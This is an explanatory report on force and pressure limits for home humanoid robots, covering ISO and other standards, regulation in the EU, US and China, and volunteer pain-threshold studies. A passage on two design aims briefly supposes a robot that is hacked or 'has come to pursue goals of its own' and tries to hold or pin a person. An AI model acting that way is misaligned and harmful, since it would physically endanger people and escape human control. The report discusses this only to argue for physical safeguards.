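# Power-and-force limiting as a physical safeguard for household humanoid robots

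## What is power-and-force limiting, and why consider it for a robot at home?

Power-and-force limiting (PFL) means running a robot so that its contact with a person stays below set limits of force and pressure. Engineers developed it for industrial robot arms that work beside people in factories. The limits first appeared in a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066). In 2025, ISO included them in a full standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2:2025). Manufacturers now take orders for humanoid robots for private homes. PFL is a natural place to start in keeping those robots from harming people, because the limits already exist and factories have years of practice in measuring against them.

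### Robots without cages

Factories traditionally fenced off industrial robots to keep people away while the machines ran. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial arm designed to share a workspace with people without a cage. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the safety rules for such machines, lists their usual features: light structures, rounded edges and sensors that feed control software designed for safety. Much of their appeal is to smaller firms, which make many products in short runs and cannot afford a large dedicated robot line.

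Even a light, rounded arm needs rules about when it may move. ISO's 2016 specification lists four modes of collaborative operation, which engineers can use separately or together.

In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters its space and stays still, with its motors powered, until the person leaves. A worker can step in to load a fresh part, and the arm then resumes without a restart. In hand guiding, the robot moves only while a person steers it and keeps a switch pressed. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, gives the example of a worker steering an arm to pick up a heavy box and set it on a truck while the robot bears the weight. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how near people are, and the robot slows as they approach, stops before they can touch it, and speeds up again as they move away.

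Under PFL, the robot keeps moving among people and may touch them, as long as the contact stays within the limits. For example, if a worker reaches across a shared bench for a screw and the robot's passing arm touches their forearm, the worker feels a nudge and the robot's arm stops.

Zanella and colleagues point out that PFL is the only mode that accounts for a physical collision. A person may lean on an arm during a monitored stop, but the arm is stationary. In hand guiding, the person touches a moving robot but commands its movement. Only PFL allows a robot that is following its own program to run into somebody. Engineers often pair it with distance sensing, so that the robot works fast in an empty area and slows to PFL speeds when someone comes close. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new standards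 clause by clause. It reports that the 2025 text has three collaborative methods and now places the monitored stop among the general safety functions.

Safety modes that rely on the robot keeping its distance or stopping are of limited use in a home. A robot that stops whenever someone comes within reach cannot hand over a cup, and in a small flat it would be stopped for much of the day. People, especially children, also move unexpectedly. Some contact with a moving robot will happen, and it must be mild enough for a person to tolerate.

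### What the limits limit

Force is the strength of a push or pull, measured in newtons. A one-kilogram bag of sugar presses on the hand that holds it with about 10 newtons. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. A push of 100 newtons through 20 square centimetres of padding produces 5 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through 0.2 square centimetres of metal edge produces 500. The standard therefore limits both force and pressure. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad or padded contact.

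A moving arm carries energy, measured in joules, into a collision. This energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a part with an effective mass of 3 kilograms (the share of the robot's mass that takes part in the collision) carries 1.5 joules at one metre per second and 6 joules at two. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which the robot delivers energy. ISO notes that this means mechanical power, not the electrical rating on a motor. For a steady push, power is force times speed, so pushing with 100 newtons at a quarter of a metre per second takes 25 watts. A cap on power therefore still allows a strong push if it is slow.

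How much force a body part can tolerate also depends on whether it can move away. Transient contact is an impact lasting under half a second in which the body part can move away. Quasi-static contact is slow or lasting pressure, including clamping, in which it cannot. A robot's forearm that swings into the shoulder of someone standing in a hallway makes transient contact. If the same forearm comes down on a hand resting on a kitchen worktop, the contact is quasi-static. In a talk covered in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots, who led the introduction of the 2016 specification, described transient contact as a bump or knock and quasi-static contact as a squeeze that could badly damage a trapped hand.

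The contact limits, most of which are based on the load at which volunteers first reported pain, are therefore at least twice as high for transient contact as for sustained contact. A real collision often starts as transient contact and becomes sustained. Zanella and colleagues describe a brief impact followed by a sustained push, and a robot that does not stop or retreat after the impact must also meet the stricter limit. This can happen in many places in a home, such as against walls, sofas and door frames.

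### The robots now on sale

A home humanoid is a general-purpose robot that a company sells or leases for household use. It has two arms and a roughly human shape, and moves on legs or wheels. Sales are just beginning. The American company 1X opened pre-orders for its soft-bodied NEO at the end of October 2025, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The price is $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X plans to deliver the first robots in the United States in 2026 and in other countries from 2027, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

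NEO will do basic chores by itself at first. For unfamiliar jobs, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot remotely.

The software that runs such machines has improved quickly but still fails often. Figure, a California company, tested its humanoid on tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes the robot had never entered. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot completed 56% of the tasks from start to finish, against 9% for a comparable version that had not first been trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour.

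### Two different aims

People who ask for a physically safe home robot may want either of two things. The injury aim is that accidental contact, such as a misjudged reach or a stumble, causes no serious injury. The overpowering aim is that the robot could not move, hold, pin or shut in someone who resists, even if its software is faulty, an intruder has taken control of it, or it has come to pursue goals of its own.

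ISO's committee wrote the contact limits to prevent injury. It had in mind a worker and a machine getting in each other's way during a job, with neither trying to restrain the other.

The aim of building a robot that a person can overpower has a more informal history. When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, he said that Tesla was building it so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it", according to The Drive. He was talking about the robot's mechanics, not its programming, which is the idea in its simplest form. But he gave no test for whether a person could overpower it, and the announced specifications fit that aim poorly. Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, reported a top speed of five miles per hour, which many adults can outrun, but also the ability to lift 150 pounds (68 kilograms). An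 adult can't count on overpowering a robot that can lift an adult's weight.

A robot can meet one aim without meeting the other. A small arm that anyone could push aside may still cut someone badly if it is holding a knife. A heavy, slow, well-padded robot may never bruise anyone but be impossible to push out of a doorway.

### Why put the bound in the body?

Contact limits work in a factory because someone checks the robot's known program against them. OSHA's procedure is to identify where on the body the robot could touch a worker and whether the contact would be transient or quasi-static, measure the force and pressure of each contact, and compare the results with the permitted values. This is feasible for an arm that repeats a few movements all day.

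A home humanoid chooses its movements with a learned model, in rooms its maker has never seen, so nobody can list every contact it might make. Figure's failed trials show how little a maker can promise about what the robot will do in a given house, though they are not evidence of danger, since failing to fold a towel is harmless. A physical limit on how hard the motors can push is attractive because it holds for any movement the software commands, including those nobody foresaw.

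Physical limits on power and force would also help protect people if someone hacked the robot. Hartmann and colleagues warn that someone with unauthorised access to a networked robot could switch off its safety functions, directly threatening the health of people nearby. A humanoid designed to be operated remotely has a network route to its controls, even if 1X lets its staff connect only when the owner agrees.

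ISO ranks safeguards with inherently safe design first, then protective measures such as stopping the robot or limiting its force, and training, signs and protective equipment last.

PFL, however, can sit at either of the top two levels. OSHA describes two ways to provide it. A manufacturer can build a robot with so little speed or payload that it lacks the energy to injure someone. Or the robot can have sensors, such as torque sensors in every joint, connected to a safety controller that slows or stops the arm when a reading gets too high. OSHA notes that robots in PFL applications usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than they are physically capable of.

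Restraint by control may be good enough for the injury aim, because the safety functions are far simpler than the learned software and engineers can test them separately. It gives less assurance for the overpowering aim, because anyone or anything that can change the safety settings can restore the robot's full strength.

The 2025 ISO rules for industrial robots accept less reliable safety electronics in a robot if its body is light and weak enough. Hartmann and colleagues describe a new Class I for these robots, whose moving structure weighs no more than 10 kilograms and which exert at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object, at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

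### From collaborative robot to collaborative application

ISO stopped using the term "collaborative robot" in its 2025 standard. Under the standard, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. According to definitions quoted by the automation supplier IDEC, a robot application includes the robot with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. It is collaborative if people and the working robot share the same safeguarded space for part of the sequence.

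Nelson Shea had already argued in the 2016 talk that a force-limited robot handling a knife is not an acceptable collaborative application and needs guarding. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) describes the revision as mostly spelling out what careful readers could infer from the older edition. But the old term did some harm. Zanella and colleagues see a risk in the belief that a cobot's design makes it inherently safe, because people who believe this take too few precautions.

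ISO illustrates the point with payloads. A small hot metal bolt is dangerous to carry near people, but a large box of paper tissues is not. Risk also depends on the robot's surroundings, so OSHA calls for a separate risk assessment for each of two identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand next to a wall, where it could trap someone, and the other next to a walkway.

These are reasons to avoid the phrase "a safe robot", and they are stronger at home than in the workplaces full of trained adults that ISO wrote for. A factory arm may be used for one application for years, but a general-purpose humanoid could fold towels, carry a pan of boiling water and put away knives within an hour, with a toddler in the room for one of the three. No engineer assesses each combination of task and people nearby. The maker can rule out some tasks, as 1X has done by blocking NEO from cooking at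 first, but each one it rules out makes the robot less general.

The objection is weaker against the aim of preventing a robot from overpowering someone. A robot's weight and motor strength stay the same from task to task, even though the objects it holds change. Whether it could hold a person down therefore depends much more on the robot itself, although even a weak robot can be hard to get past if the person is in a corner or the door is closed.

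## Must a robot sold for the home obey these limits?

As of December 2026, a company can sell a humanoid for household use in the United States, the European Union or China without showing that the robot stays within the contact limits. The standard that contains the limits excludes household robots, and the rules that do cover them are general, voluntary or unfinished. No law sets a maximum force that the robot's arm may exert, although a maker whose robot breaks someone's arm may still have to recall it or pay damages.

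A standard is an agreement among experts and companies on how to do something, and following it is normally voluntary. But companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification, explains Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). This demand for certification works well in factories, where the buyer is an employer with legal duties towards its workers, but a family choosing a robot is unlikely to ask for its pressure measurements.

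### What the industrial standards leave out

ISO 10218 does not cover a humanoid sold as a consumer product for household use. Part 1 of the standard deals with the robot as it leaves the maker, and Part 2 deals with the finished application, including the contact limits. ISO restricts Part 1 to industrial environments and excludes consumer products for household use, service robots that the public can access, healthcare robots, and the lifting or transporting of people. ISO (2025) repeats those exclusions in Part 2. A household humanoid that helps its owner out of bed is also excluded because it lifts a person.

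Makers of home robots can still choose to apply the limits. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, notes that the standard's safety principles can also be used for non-industrial robots. 1X, for example, could measure NEO's arms against the contact limits and publish the results, but ISO 10218 does not require it to.

Even for factory robots, the limits are guidance rather than requirements, because they appear in Annex M of Part 2, which ISO labels "informative". The main text refers to the annex, so an engineer who uses other values should expect to have to justify them. ISO is also revising the values under the designation ISO 15066-1.

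The standard has more legal weight in the European Union. According to IBF Solutions, both parts became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A maker that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers of home humanoids cannot rely on this because their products are outside the standard's scope.

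Legs raise a separate problem because a walking robot may fall over when the power fails, while an ordinary robot arm stays where it is. The proposal for a new ISO standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, pointed out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance.

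The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Franklin told a humanoid conference that experts struggled to agree on what a humanoid is, so they grouped together all robots that could fall when the power fails. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, so publication is due around May 2028. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft under review, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

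That draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments, such as household robots, for which it refers readers to another standard, ISO 13482. If a company sells the same walking robot to warehouses and to families, the draft standard will cover only the robots in warehouses, even though the people there are trained adults and a home may have a toddler.

### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a safety standard for home humanoids. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry for people, but its scope description warned that "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" existed on pain or injury limits for collisions (ISO, 2014). The technical specification with the contact limits was published two years later.

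ISO has since published test methods for the 2014 edition in a technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1. It includes tests of how badly a moving robot could injure someone in a collision, and of how well a robot controls its force in intended and unintended contact. These tests give makers a common way to measure, but a technical report cannot set requirements.

The final draft of a new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has been at the approval stage since 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. It covers service robots in both personal and commercial use.

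ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier public draft, defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, and an "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. Neither definition contains a number, and both depend on judgement. The draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction and force control, but it does not list ISO/TS 15066 as an indispensable document, so it does not incorporate the cobot limits by reference.

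A standard for homes could reasonably set different limits from the factory ones, because a force that barely bothers a warehouse employee might hurt a four-year-old. In a footnote about two older standards, on body measurements and on how fast people approach machines, the 2024 draft tells makers to check whether the figures suit their users, "especially for elderly people and children". The same caution would apply to the contact limits. Still, a cautious number would give makers something to test against, whereas a definition based on "unacceptable risk" allows two companies to reach very different answers for the same arm.

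The draft also contains a version of the overpowering aim, defining a low-power wearable robot as one "that a user can overpower". Wearable robots include powered leg braces and exoskeletons. The category makes sense because a wearer needs to be able to resist a brace that bends their knee the wrong way. A humanoid with its arms around a person raises the same concern, but the definition applies only to robots that people wear.

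Some critics doubt that ISO 13482 suits humanoids. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) objects that ISO did not design the standard for two-legged walking or AI decision-making. The 2024 draft revision may partly address this, since it has clauses on instability during travel and after a collision, and another on autonomous decisions.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the safety standards for household appliances, is preparing its own standard for home robots, IEC 63682. Its scope, as given in VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers foreseeable hazards to "all persons" who encounter an indoor household robot, which would include children and visitors. The German comment period on the draft ended on 15 July 2026. This is the only one of these standards being written specifically for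 homes, so it would be a natural place for a household force limit, but the published scope does not mention one.

### What European and American law require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike a standard, it binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU. It requires makers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, including where people and machines share a space, but it does not give a force limit in newtons. As with the directive, harmonised standards are meant to supply such details.

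The regulation may not apply to every home humanoid. It exempts household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A humanoid that loads a washing machine might count as a household appliance, but the argument is weaker if it can also carry furniture or help in a workshop. Standards committees are preparing for both possibilities. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that matches its clauses to the Machinery Regulation, while the IEC's draft belongs to the family of appliance standards. Both sets of rules require the robot to be safe, but neither requires the maker to meet the contact limits.

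The EU's AI Act governs how a robot's AI system makes decisions and does not limit the strength of the robot's joints. Robot Today expects regulators to class many humanoids as high-risk AI systems, which would require risk management and human oversight.

In the United States, the best-known standard for robots that operate among the public is UL 3300, published by UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), a non-profit standards body. Staff from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for consumer goods, joined the early discussions. *Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) records a two-day meeting at which the group went through a list of robots and decided which to include. The log describes the result as a potential voluntary standard.

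The scope in ULSE's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024) refers to service robots for commercial use and excludes robots that steady or move people, whether in hospitals, care facilities or homes. A later article, ULSE's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025), describes the standard more broadly, as covering robots used by or near general consumers, but its examples are restaurants, grocery stores and banks. A maker might choose to have a home humanoid tested against UL 3300, but the standard was clearly written for other places.

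This is a pity, because one of its rules comes closer than anything in the other documents to the aim of preventing a robot from overpowering a person. ULSE's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that a robot with arms or other manipulators must not entrap a person. ULSE also requires speed limits that depend on the robot's height and mass, and safeguards for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The entrapment rule is probably meant for accidents, such as a customer caught between a robot's arm and a counter. A stricter test would be whether a person could break free from a robot that was trying to hold them.

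OSHA, the workplace regulator, recognised the testing company UL LLC as a certifier for UL 3300 from 31 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025). This gives the standard some official standing and helps employers who want certified robots, but it does not require anyone to certify a robot for a private home.

American consumer law applies to home humanoids mostly after a problem appears. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall. The commission has no mandatory standard for humanoids. It can write one, but the act requires it to rely on voluntary standards where these would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow them.

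Injured people can also sue. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq in 2026 argues that the United States has no coherent regulatory framework for home humanoids, and that existing liability law fits them badly. To prove a design defect, for example, an injured owner has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, which is difficult if the robot's software has kept learning since the sale. The lawyer thinks it may be easier to claim that the maker failed to warn buyers, for instance about when the robot might topple or grip too hard.

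The contact limits are voluntary, but they could still matter if an injured owner sued the robot's maker. The owner might argue that a careful company would have met them, and the company might reply that ISO excluded consumer products from the standard. It is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer. Makers have a reason to be careful because they could be sued, but that risk does not establish a specific limit to design to.

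### China's planned mandatory standards

China has gone further than the United States or the EU towards rules specifically for humanoids, but its mandatory rules are still being planned. On 28 February 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry released a national standard system for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes six parts, which include computing, limbs, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

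This system is largely a plan for standards that committees have yet to write, so Robot Today overstates it by calling it a complete national standard for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that in August the ministry was still proposing to produce at least 100 key standards by 2028.

China's market regulator then approved six standards for humanoids in October, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The one that Gasgoo names covers how robots perceive their surroundings, and its number begins with "GB/T", which marks a recommended standard. Companies can choose whether to adopt GB/T standards, as ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) explains, but one becomes binding in practice where a government regulation cites it.

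On 2 December 2026, the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The mechanical safety standard is the most likely place for a legally binding limit on force. The public consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start the projects (unwire.hk, 2026, *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴*). *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that 18 months are allowed for writing each standard. If work starts promptly, the mechanical safety standard could be ready around mid-2028, about the same time as ISO 25785-1.

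Another of the nine, on ethics, is aimed at robots that work closely with people in settings such as home care and childcare. Stan reports that users would have to agree before any intimate physical contact. This rule would govern whether the robot may touch someone, not how hard it can push, and the robot's software would have to enforce it.

### What the IEEE study group found missing

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, set up a study group to work out which standards humanoids need. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports three main gaps. There is no agreed way to classify humanoids by type and level of risk. There are no adequate tests of how stable they are in ordinary, cluttered surroundings. There is also too little guidance on how they should interact physically and psychologically with people,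 especially those without training.

The group regards stability as the most urgent of these because a humanoid, unlike a cobot, can tip over onto a person. It cites an average height of 163 centimetres and weight of 66 kilograms from a database of more than 160 models. A robot of that weight could keep every joint within the contact limits and still hurt someone by falling on them. The group therefore thinks extending the current safety requirements will not be enough.

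It also predicts that future humanoids will hold people, such as when helping an elderly person out of bed, which it describes as "beyond the collaborative standard". A robot strong enough to lift an adult out of bed could also hold them there against their will. A standard for this kind of care would have to allow large forces when the person wants them and prevent them when the person resists, which a single force limit cannot do.

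The group proposes that ASTM, an American standards organisation, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. Under that plan, ISO would set any force limit for the home. The group worries that the bodies will otherwise produce conflicting rules. Some risk of this already exists because ISO and the IEC are both writing standards that could apply to the same household robot. ISO has also begun work on ISO 25874, which covers safety requirements common to industrial and service robots and was a working draft in January 2026.

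A lack of research is probably not the main obstacle. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards, which were lagging behind the technology.

| Document | Does it cover a home humanoid? | Does it set a force number? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
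| ISO 10218-1:2025 | No, industrial robots only | Yes, 50 newtons for the weakest class of robot | No, but harmonised in the EU for industrial robots |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | No, industrial applications only | Yes, the contact limits in Annex M, as guidance | No, but harmonised in the EU for industrial applications |
| ISO 25785-1 | No, industrial balancing robots only | None in its published scope | No, a committee draft in June 2026 |
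| ISO 13482:2014 | Yes, as a personal care robot | No agreed pain or injury limits for collisions existed at publication | No, voluntary |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Yes, as a service robot | None in the 2024 draft's definition of hazardous force | No, unpublished in June 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Probably, as an indoor household robot | None in its published scope | No, a draft in 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Doubtful, written mainly for commercial robots | None in ULSE's summary, which bars entrapment | No, voluntary |
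| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes | No | Yes, including a duty to report hazards |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Yes, unless the robot counts as an exempt household appliance | No | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
| China's humanoid standard system (2026) | Yes | No, it is a framework for other standards | No, and GB/T standards under it are voluntary unless a regulation cites them |
| China's planned mandatory standard on mechanical safety | Yes, as a humanoid | Not yet settled | Not yet, a proposal in December 2026 |

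## How were the contact limits measured, and whom do they cover?

Researchers based the force limits on published injury reports and the pressure limits on an experiment in which volunteers signalled when a probe began to hurt. Both projects took place in Germany under the DGUV, the umbrella body of the country's statutory accident insurers. These insurers pay when an employee gets hurt at work, so they wanted to know how hard a robot may touch a worker. Their focus on workers also determined who took part in the tests.

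### Injury reports and the force limits

BGIA (2009), the DGUV's research institute for occupational safety, published an initial set of limits known as the BG/BGIA recommendations. Its staff searched the literature for injuries from external mechanical stress and worked out limits for 15 body regions. According to KANBrief (2010), a German newsletter on safety standards, they then checked the values with random laboratory tests. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a later guide for companies, reports that the force limits are based on 180 literature sources.

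BGIA limited how severe an injury could be, without considering pain. A collision may bruise a worker but must not cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other skeletal damage. Any injury must also stay within category 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), on which doctors grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

The permitted force is the smaller of the force limit and the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. In the recommendations' worked example for a hand, BGIA assumes a force limit of 135 newtons and a pressure limit of 50 newtons per square centimetre. The two limits permit the same force when the contact area is 2.7 square centimetres, the area of a square about 16 millimetres across. Above that area, the permitted force stays at 135 newtons. Below it, the pressure limit is stricter and the permitted force shrinks with the area, so an edge of 1 square centimetre may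 press with only 50 newtons.

ISO's 2016 specification has almost the same clamping force limits as the BG/BGIA recommendations. The values for the skull, face, chest, forearm and thigh are identical, and the value for the hand rose from 135 to 140 newtons. So the force limits have never been based on reports of pain. DGUV now describes these nearly unchanged limits as thresholds for injuries below AIS 1, although BGIA had tolerated injuries up to and including AIS 1.

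### Pain reports and the pressure limits

The pressure limits come from *Kollaborierende Roboter*, a University of Mainz study by Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014). The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. They measured each person in three rounds at 29 points on the body, from the middle of the forehead to the calf.

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how researchers measured the limits with an algometer, a device that presses on the body and records the load. They placed the volunteer on a test bench and fixed the body part in position. A small square plunger with rounded edges then pressed on it with steadily rising force, while a film on the plunger recorded how the pressure spread. The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure turned into pain.

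Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median volunteer reported pain at 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth did so at 9 newtons or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. On the pad of the index finger of the weaker hand, the median was 58 newtons, with the most sensitive tenth at 35 or less and the least sensitive tenth at 102 or more. Men tolerated more force than women, and metal workers more than people in other jobs. Age made little difference, at least between 18 and 66.

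Because pain thresholds varied so much, setting the limits meant choosing whom they would protect. The pressure limits are set at the third quartile of the results, the pressure by which about three-quarters of the measurements had already reached pain. At the chewing muscle the limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre, while the median volunteer felt pain at 66. A robot that keeps to the limit can therefore still hurt most people. To spare nine volunteers in ten, the limit would have to be about 34 instead of 110 at the chewing muscle, and about 84 instead of 270 on the finger pad. A maker of home robots could adopt these lower values now, since the data already exist.

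The table below gives the limits DGUV lists for six regions. Where test points within a region have different pressure limits, the table shows the range.

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Impact force (N) | Impact pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | No value | No value |
| Face | 65 | 110 | No value | No value |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 | 240–340 |
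| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 320 | 360–380 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 380–600 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220–250 | 440 | 440–500 |

For scale, 140 newtons on the chest is about the weight of a 14-kilogram child.

### Doubling for impacts, and the gap at the head

The impact limits are twice the clamping limits. The Mainz team tested only slow pressing, so the limits for short blows needed another basis. DGUV traces the factor of two to two older publications, one of them a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance, and reports that the literature gives multipliers of at least two and usually more. It considers the factor conservative enough but says further research is in preparation.

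BGIA's 2009 limits on impact force were more cautious than those in the 2016 table. They were at most one and a half times its clamping limits. For the thigh, BGIA allowed 250 newtons on impact and 220 in clamping, whereas the 2016 table permits 440 newtons on impact.

The table has no multiplier for the skull, forehead or face. DGUV wants the layout of the workplace to rule out any contact with the head, even when people misuse the machine in foreseeable ways. If a company cannot fully rule out such contact, it must minimize and measure it. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed.

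A factory can follow this rule by bolting the arm to a bench and keeping its movements below the worker's shoulders. The rule would be almost impossible to keep at home, where a toddler's head is level with an adult's hip, people lie on sofas and floors, and a humanoid's hands have to work at all of these heights. The table provides no impact limit for the head, the part of the body that most needs one.

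### The Magdeburg tests

Engineers and doctors in Magdeburg later tested both kinds of contact on volunteers, in a series of studies that ended with the DGUV project FP 430. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report about 29,000 individual results from work between 2015 and 2019. Five groups of 11 to 41 people took part. The researchers began with arms and legs, and moved to the rest of the body after finding that pain started at forces far below those that cause severe injury.

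The clamping tests used the same type of algometer as in Mainz. The volunteer held a three-position switch and moved it to the last position at the first slight pain, which made the rod recoil at once. For impacts, a pendulum swung a weight of about 6 or 16 kilograms into the body part. Each swing was slightly faster than the one before, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop".

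The team tested each kind of contact with two probes. One was small, made of aluminium with rounded edges, and represented a fairly sharp robot part. The other was larger, made of soft foam, and represented a blunt or padded part. Straps and cushions held the body part still. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not anticipate a blow and tense their muscles.

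Measurements with the foam probe show that some force limits are well above the level that causes pain. Behrens and Pliske also used the third quartile, and for clamping they arrived at 60 to 90 newtons on the chest, where the existing limit is 140, and 70 newtons at the shoulder joint, where the limit is 210. All 200 shoulder measurements ended at or below 168 newtons, so a padded robot arm pressing there with the full permitted force would have hurt every volunteer. On the hand, the values were 130 to 190 newtons, close to or above the existing limit of 140. These results do not prove that the force limits are unsafe, because the limits are meant to prevent injury, but they do show that a robot within the limits can still cause pain.

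The pendulum results also cast doubt on using a single factor of two. The impact force that people could tolerate ranged from 1.1 times the clamping force at the temple to 2.8 times at a finger joint, and it was less than double at 17 of the 28 points tested. Doubling the clamping limit is cautious for most of the hand, the part a factory robot is most likely to hit, but it sets too high a limit for the breastbone (1.2 times), the abdomen (1.3) and the thigh (1.4). For the chest, Behrens and Pliske propose an impact limit of 110 to 120 newtons, less than half the 280 in the table.

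### A dispute over the pressure limits

To check that their methods matched those of Mainz, the Magdeburg team repeated the earlier clamping test on a control group of 11 people. The median forces agreed fairly well, at 14 newtons in Magdeburg and 15 in Mainz for the chewing muscle, and 47 and 58 for the finger pad. The median pressures were much lower in Magdeburg, at 26 newtons per square centimetre compared with 66 for the chewing muscle, and 53 compared with 185 for the finger pad.

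Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's pain thresholds, and strongly recommended replacing them. The next table compares the clamping pressures, in newtons per square centimetre, from the BG/BGIA recommendations, ISO's specification and the Magdeburg proposal.

| Body region | 2009 recommendations | 2016 specification | 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 30 | 110–130 | 60–110 |
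| Face | 20 | 110 | 30 |
| Chest | 45 | 120–170 | 60–70 |
| Forearm and wrist | 50 | 180–190 | 60–80 |
| Hand and fingers | 60 | 190–300 | 60–180 |
| Thigh and knee | 80 | 220–250 | 80–130 |

A study of 11 people is weak evidence for overturning one of 100. But the two teams measured similar forces with a similar probe, so the volunteers probably reacted alike, and the difference more likely comes from how each team calculated peak pressure from its film readings. For example, the Magdeburg team smoothed its pressure images to remove noise, which tends to lower peaks. Behrens and Pliske suspect that Mainz may have analysed its data differently, but did not establish how.

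Other evidence favours the lower figures. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, a 2022 study of 40 men, found that average pressure at pain onset ranged from 22 to 113 newtons per square centimetre across 29 body parts. The Magdeburg control group's averages ranged from 31 to 151. Until someone settles the matter, a careful maker of home robots would design to the 2019 values. It would also have to measure its robot's pressure the way the Magdeburg team did, because a limit from one method means little for readings from another.

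### What a pain limit can and cannot show

A limit based on pain is normally stricter than one based on injury, because healthy people feel pain before their tissue is damaged. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* distinguishes the pain threshold, where a feeling of pressure becomes painful, from the onset of injury, which it describes as swelling or a minor bruise.

The volunteer studies mostly support this. In 12,047 measurements, Muttray and colleagues saw 16 small bruises, about one in every 750, on the pelvis, thigh or calf of ten people. They also occasionally saw irritated or grazed skin. In Magdeburg, the volunteers' insurer never had to settle a claim. The margin between the onset of pain and the most that people can bear also seems wide. The 2022 study found that pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part, and reached the maximum bearable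 level at 90 to 430.

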